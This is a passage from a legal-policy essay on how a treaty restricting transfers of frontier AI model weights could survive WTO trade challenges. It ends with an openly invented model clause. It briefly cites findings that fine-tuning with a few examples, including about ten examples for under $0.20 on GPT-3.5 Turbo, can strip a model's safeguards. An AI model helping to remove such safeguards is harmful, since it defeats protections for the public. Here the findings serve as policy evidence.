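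Unlike a company that sells CFCs, a company that sells model weights still has them after the sale, and buyers can pass on copies while keeping their own. This difference hardly weakens A's legal argument and may help it, because A can stress that it could never recall the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards in minutes. A would need similar evidence about its own models.

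Enforcement suffers much more, because a thief has to steal the weights only once, whereas a CFC smuggler has to keep bringing in new loads. This can also create a legal problem, because under the ruling on retreaded tyres a ban must make a material contribution to its aim. If covered weights regularly leaked, A would struggle to show that stopping lawful sales still protected anyone.

### General use and a defined hazard

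CFCs had many ordinary uses, such as in refrigerators and spray cans, but each kilogram did the same damage whoever released it. The harm from an AI model, by contrast, depends on what its user does. One customer may use it to design drugs and another to design a pathogen. In this respect, weights resemble thiodiglycol more than CFCs.

This difference weakens the legal argument more than any of the others. Whether a ban passes the necessity test depends partly on how much legitimate trade it prevents, and most trade in covered models would be legitimate. The treaties on chemicals and wildlife also identify what they control by substance or species, while the example clause uses a crude computing threshold. Lists of models graded by tested capability would reduce this problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention's treatment of Schedule 2 chemicals shows that states will accept a flat ban even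 on products with peaceful uses, but those were named chemicals with a known route to a weapon.

### A small coalition and near-universal membership

The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 with only about 30 parties, but they accounted for most of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could begin similarly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes an agreement between the NATO countries and China. Gomes cites 2025 figures that put about three-quarters of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, so such a coalition could control most of the supply.

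It would still leave more than 130 WTO members outside. A owes C the same treatment whether C is the only non-party or one of many, but in practice a small coalition weakens the legal argument. It creates many more possible complainants and makes the treaty less persuasive as evidence that the world regards the weights as dangerous. An exemption for non-parties with equal safeguards would help with both problems.

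The enforcement problem depends on what non-parties can build. Finke recommends letting members leave at four months' notice, so that they can respond if a non-party suddenly catches up. He bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. The parties to the ozone treaty had more time, because a chemical plant in a non-party country would have added to the damage gradually. With AI, a non-party that trained a single new model could use it to supply every buyer that A had turned away.

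### Disputed risk and settled science

Governments signed the ozone treaty while researchers were still working out what caused the hole over Antarctica, though people now remember it as a response to settled science. Within months, researchers had stronger evidence that CFCs were the cause. A more lasting difference from AI is that scientists could measure the ozone loss, whereas the worst predicted harms from AI have not happened and specialists disagree about how likely they are.

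That disagreement weakens A's legal argument but doesn't defeat it, since a WTO member may rely on a respected minority opinion. A would have more difficulty showing that its ban reduces the danger. Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards services and supply chains that nobody monitors. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its developer's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. C could cite this as proof that the remote access A allows is dangerous too. A could answer that a developer can screen fine-tuning requests or stop offering the service, but has no such control over weights on a buyer's computer.

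Ratifying governments might also disagree about which risk they were addressing. Finke lists several, including human extinction, engineered pandemics and unemployment. To qualify for the GATT's health exception, stopping the sale of weights would have to be necessary for health. A treaty that named all of these risks would be harder to defend under that exception, because fear of job losses would not count as a health reason.

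### Downloads and borders

Customs officers can open a container of waste, test a gas cylinder or check a diamond parcel against its certificate, but they cannot inspect a download in the same way. This is almost entirely an enforcement problem, because WTO law does not require a government to apply its export rules at the border. Instead, A could apply the ban where the weights are stored. It would have few places to watch because only a handful of companies can train a covered model.

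Control at the source would not work for models that people can already download. According to Gomes, the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free tools let people run smaller ones on ordinary computers. Most of these models are far below the example clause's threshold. But if a covered model became public, border checks could not stop people in C from obtaining it, and a continued ban on private sales of the same weights would be very hard to defend as necessary.

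## How an AI treaty could be drafted to avoid the conflict

A and B cannot take away C's WTO rights through their own treaty. Only WTO members as a body can do that without C's consent. Drafters can still settle the conflict between A and B, ask the WTO for permission, and write the ban so that A has a fair chance of winning if C complains. Existing AI texts contain little that drafters could copy for this purpose.

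### What existing texts provide

Under Article 27 of the Council of Europe's AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024), parties that have "already concluded" an agreement on the same matters may keep applying it to each other, as long as they respect the convention's object and purpose. The Council of Europe's official explanatory report says these agreements include "international trade agreements".

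That works as a yielding clause with a limit. The limit matters little in a convention of broad human rights principles, which seldom conflict with trade rules, but it would matter a great deal in an AI treaty. The example clause is meant to stop weights from spreading, so a GATT right to buy them freely would defeat its purpose, and the AI treaty would in effect prevail between A and B. Article 27 does not cover non-parties, so C's rights would not change. Its second paragraph lets EU members apply EU rules among themselves. The EU would probably want the same in an AI treaty, because its law generally forbids members to restrict exports to each other.

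Article 3 does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, provided those activities comply with international law, and it excludes national defence. An AI treaty with the same exclusions would let a party send weights to an ally's army. It would also weaken A's argument under the GATT's security exceptions, since A could hardly justify the ban as a security measure if the treaty it was based on excluded security.

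The rules on joining are a poor model too. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven other states that helped write the convention may sign it. Once it is in force, any other state needs an invitation, which requires the parties' unanimous consent. If an AI treaty worked like this, B could veto C's membership, and A could no longer argue that C had chosen to stay out.

The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification. The European Union ratified it on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

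The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It has no clause on trade agreements or other treaties, so the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules would apply to any conflict with them. A footnote mentions the GATT only as an example of a treaty that a later one replaced. Yet the draft lists trade restrictions and economic sanctions among the steps to try before using force.

### Six tools and the states they bind

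The agreement that founded the WTO contains the procedures for changing or suspending WTO rules. The table compares these procedures with the tools that parties could use on their own.

| Tool | Who must agree | States bound | Would it defeat C's WTO complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause giving the AI treaty priority over named trade agreements | The parties to the AI treaty | Those parties | No |
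| WTO waiver (Article IX:3) | WTO members by consensus or, failing that, three-quarters of them | All WTO members | Yes, while it lasts |
| Authoritative interpretation (Article IX:2) | Three-quarters of WTO members | All WTO members | Yes, if it only interprets |
| WTO amendment (Article X) | Two-thirds of members for most provisions, all of them for the most-favoured-nation rules | Usually only members that accept it | Only if C accepts it |
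| Matching clause in a regional trade agreement | Normally every party to that agreement | Those parties | No, but it could stop C's claim under that agreement |
| Pledge not to bring complaints | The states that make it | Those states | Only if C makes it too |

A waiver is the most practical way to bind C against its will. The parties would send their request to the WTO council for goods, services or intellectual property, which has up to 90 days to consider it before reporting to the Ministerial Conference. Since nobody has settled whether weights are goods or services, the parties should request a waiver of obligations under both the GATT and the GATS. The General Council acts for the Ministerial Conference between its meetings, so the parties would not have to wait for ministers to meet in 2028.

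A decision to grant a waiver must state the exceptional circumstances that justify it, the conditions that apply and the date it ends. If a waiver lasts more than a year, members review it annually and may extend, change or end it. A permanent ban on transfers would therefore depend on members continuing to extend the waiver.

Requesting a waiver carries a risk because the WTO's *Understanding in Respect of Waivers of Obligations* requires a member to explain what prevents it from reaching its aims by measures consistent with the GATT. If the request failed, C could quote that explanation against A. The parties should therefore state, as the diamond waiver did, that they want the waiver for legal certainty and do not concede a breach. Even if the waiver were granted, C could still bring a non-violation complaint, though it would struggle to show what benefit it had lost.

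An authoritative interpretation needs no end date. Members could declare, for example, that the GATT's health exception covers restrictions on weights that published tests have shown to be dangerous. They could not use an interpretation to rewrite the rules, because Article IX:2 forbids interpretations that undermine the amendment procedure. *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) applies this limit to proposals on the consensus rule and concludes that an interpretation that substantively changed the text would be open to challenge. A declaration that Article XI:1 does not apply to parties to the AI treaty would probably fail for the same reason. WTO members appear never to have adopted an interpretation under Article IX:2.

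Amendments are slower and weaker against C. Members have at least 90 days to reach consensus on sending a proposal out for acceptance. If they don't, a two-thirds majority can send it. A change to the GATT's general exceptions would take effect once two-thirds of members had accepted it, but only among those members. The conference can decide by a three-quarters majority that a member that refuses an important amendment may leave the WTO or stay only with the conference's consent. Members seem very unlikely to threaten C with that over AI weights.

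Every WTO member, including C, would have to accept a change to the most-favoured-nation rule itself. Drafters could try to avoid this by amending GATT Article XX, which can excuse a breach of any GATT rule, but opponents would object that this amended the most-favoured-nation rule indirectly. Amending WTO rules can also take more than a decade. In August 2003, members waived certain limits on exporting medicines made under compulsory licences. They agreed in December 2005 to make the change permanent, but the amendment did not take effect until January 2017.

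The parties might also ask to attach their treaty to the WTO as a plurilateral agreement, one that binds only some members. This requires consensus, so C could block it. Even if C did not, the treaty would create no obligations for C, because under the WTO agreement plurilateral agreements create none for members outside them.

Matching clauses would be useful in regional agreements that protect data transfers. C might accept one in return for something it wants, such as secure remote access. A pledge between A and B not to bring complaints would be easier to obtain but less reliable. In the case between Peru and Guatemala, the WTO Appellate Body accepted that a member could give up its right to complain if it did so clearly, but appeared to limit this to the settlement of particular disputes. If B broke a general pledge, a panel might still hear its complaint, and A would have to seek a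 remedy under the AI treaty.

### The cost of asking, and the risk of abuse

In a vote of all 166 members, 42 could block a waiver or an interpretation by withholding support. The European Union alone has 27 votes. A treaty between the United States, China and their closest partners would therefore need the support of dozens of countries that cannot train covered models and would give up the chance to buy them.

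Members also dislike voting. According to Naidu, Australia argues that a vote is already the lawful fallback when consensus fails, while India and the African and least developed country groups defend consensus without qualification. Forcing a vote would turn a request about AI into a fight over how the WTO makes decisions. If the parties waited for consensus instead, any member could demand concessions, perhaps on farm subsidies or medicines. Just two members stopped the renewal of the e-commerce moratorium in March 2026.

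A rejected waiver request would not prove that the ban was unlawful, but it would embarrass A before a panel. Governments may reasonably prefer not to request one, as with most environmental treaties. It is safer to write a ban that can be justified under the general exceptions and to seek a waiver as additional protection. A treaty that depended entirely on the waiver would risk losing its legal protection at the first annual review.

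Countries could also misuse the clause giving the AI treaty priority to protect their own companies. Suppose A wants to shield its cloud companies from a rival in B. Under a broad clause, A could refuse licences for weights the rival needs, call the refusal a safety measure, and tell B that B had given up its trade rights. Drafters can reduce this risk by giving priority only to specific duties, as NAFTA did for environmental treaties, and by requiring countries to use the measure least inconsistent with trade rules. Some risk would remain, because officials who want to favour a domestic company can usually find a security concern to cite.

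### Terms that would strengthen A's defence

A would benefit most if the treaty treated a non-party with equal safeguards like a party, as the Montreal Protocol does. C would then have less reason to join, since it could get the weights without paying for the treaty body or accepting its future decisions. That weaker incentive seems acceptable if C admits inspectors, because the treaty's aim is to keep weights secure, and membership is only one way to achieve it.

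A should also restrict weights at home as strictly as it restricts their export, by legally requiring licences for domestic transfers and secure storage. The exception in GATT Article XX(d) requires export controls to enforce a domestic law, and the storage requirement would give A such a law. Domestic companies would object to the cost, and some universities might not be able to meet the storage standard.

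Licensing also needs a fair procedure. In its first shrimp ruling, the Appellate Body criticised the United States for giving countries that applied for certification no formal hearing, no written reasons and no appeal. It treated these failings as arbitrary discrimination, separate from its other objections to the scheme. Published criteria, reasons and an independent review would meet this criticism. They would also make it harder for officials to favour a domestic company. Some test results would have to stay secret, but a tribunal could examine them in private.

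### Keeping secrets during inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention faced the same difficulty, because chemical companies feared that inspectors would take confidential details of their processes. Its Confidentiality Annex requires the inspecting organisation to request only the information it needs and to inspect in the least intrusive way. The organisation grades information by sensitivity and shows it only to staff who need it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. After a serious breach, the organisation's head can lift an employee's immunity from national courts. A special commission handles disputes between the organisation and a member state.

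After five years, a model's weights will probably have lost most of their commercial value, but they may still be able to help someone make a pathogen, so the duty of secrecy should not expire. Under the annex, the organisation is also not liable for its employees' breaches. An AI treaty should make the organisation liable, so that A can meet its duty under TRIPS to protect trade secrets.

*If Anyone Builds It* includes several sensible precautions in its draft treaty. Agency staff see training data under supervision, their access is logged, the data is protected against copying, and the inspected party helps approve the inspectors. But another article lets the agency's head share detailed information with parties or the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Such a wide exception would give a foreign owner little assurance of secrecy. A narrower one could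 allow warnings about what a model can do but prohibit release of its weights.

### The revised clause

The following version replaces the example clause. Like the original, it is invented.

1. *Definitions.* A covered model is a model trained using more than 10^26 operations, unless the treaty body finds that it lacks every dangerous capability listed in Annex A. The treaty body may add a smaller model that has such a capability. To transfer weights is to give another person a copy or to move a copy to another country. Remote access is not a transfer.
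2. *Security.* Each party shall require by law that anyone who holds the weights of a covered model in its territory protect them to the standard in Annex B.
3. *Licences.* No party shall allow anyone under its jurisdiction to transfer the weights of a covered model, at home or abroad, without a licence. It shall grant the licence if the recipient meets the standard in Annex B and is in a qualifying state.
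4. *Qualifying states.* A state qualifies, whether or not it is a party, if it applies safeguards equivalent to paragraphs 2, 3 and 6 and admits the treaty's inspectors. The treaty body shall decide each application within 120 days and give written reasons. Any state may join this treaty.
5. *Review.* Each party shall publish its licensing criteria, give written reasons for any refusal, and allow the applicant and the intended recipient to appeal to an independent tribunal.
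6. *Publication.* No party shall publish the weights of a covered model or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so.
7. *Remote access.* No party shall deny remote access to the residents of another state because that state has not joined this treaty.
8. *Inspection.* Each party's regulator shall give the treaty's inspectors access to the weights of covered models on the holder's premises. Inspectors shall take no copy and shall report only what bears on compliance. The treaty body shall compensate the holder for any loss that a leak by its inspectors causes, and shall not plead immunity against the claim.
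9. *Other agreements.* Between parties, the duties in this article prevail over the trade agreements listed in Annex C where a party cannot comply with both. If several measures would be equally effective, a party shall choose the one least inconsistent with those agreements. This article does not affect the rights of non-parties.
10. *The WTO.* The parties shall jointly request a WTO waiver for measures that this article requires, and shall not bring WTO complaints against each other over such measures. If a non-party wins a complaint, the parties shall share the cost of any compensation.

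Paragraph 1 keeps the threshold but exempts harmless models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most proposals for AI treaties start from computing power, with limits from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, and that researchers regard such limits as an "initial filter". Tests would then clear the weather-forecasting model. Tests give better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer hard questions about pathogens is probably safe in that respect, while one that can may still be no help to a novice. A would therefore have stronger grounds for its exemptions than for some of its refusals. The definition of a transfer settles the dispute over remote access. Like China's draft, it covers a firm that copies weights to its own servers abroad.

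The security duty in paragraph 2 and the domestic licence in paragraph 3 end the unrestricted use at home that C could have criticised. A party must now grant a licence to anyone who meets the standard, so officials have much less discretion than under the original second paragraph. The licence may still count as a restriction under Article XI:1, and A would then have to defend it on health grounds.

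Paragraph 4 replaces the ban on non-parties with a test that applies to A, B and C alike. B no longer gets weights merely because it signed. C could still object that a careful buyer cannot qualify if its government refuses inspections. A similar objection succeeded in the first shrimp case. A could answer that the government might seize the weights, a risk with no equivalent in that case. Membership is open, so C can also join if it wants a vote on the standards.

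Paragraph 5 allows both the seller and the foreign buyer to appeal, because a seller with many other customers might not bother. Paragraph 6 keeps its original wording but now affects fewer models, since a developer may publish the weights of any model that the tests have cleared.

In return for the restriction, paragraph 7 forbids excluding non-parties because they have not joined the treaty. A developer could still exclude a customer for other reasons, such as trying to attack a hospital. The paragraph would also make a waiver easier to obtain, although a government worried about espionage might reject the paragraph.

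Under paragraph 8, the national regulator asks for access and brings the inspectors along. This fits the exceptions to source-code rules in trade agreements better than a demand by an international agency would. The ban on copies and the right to compensation protect trade secrets, which the original did not.

Paragraph 9 settles conflicts between A and B as far as the law of treaties allows, though a WTO panel might ignore it. It expressly leaves C's rights unchanged. If C won at the WTO, A would still owe the other parties a duty to refuse an unsafe sale. Paragraph 10 eases that burden by spreading the cost. C would have to agree to any compensation, and WTO law treats compensation as a temporary substitute for compliance, so A could not use it to gain a permanent right to keep the ban.
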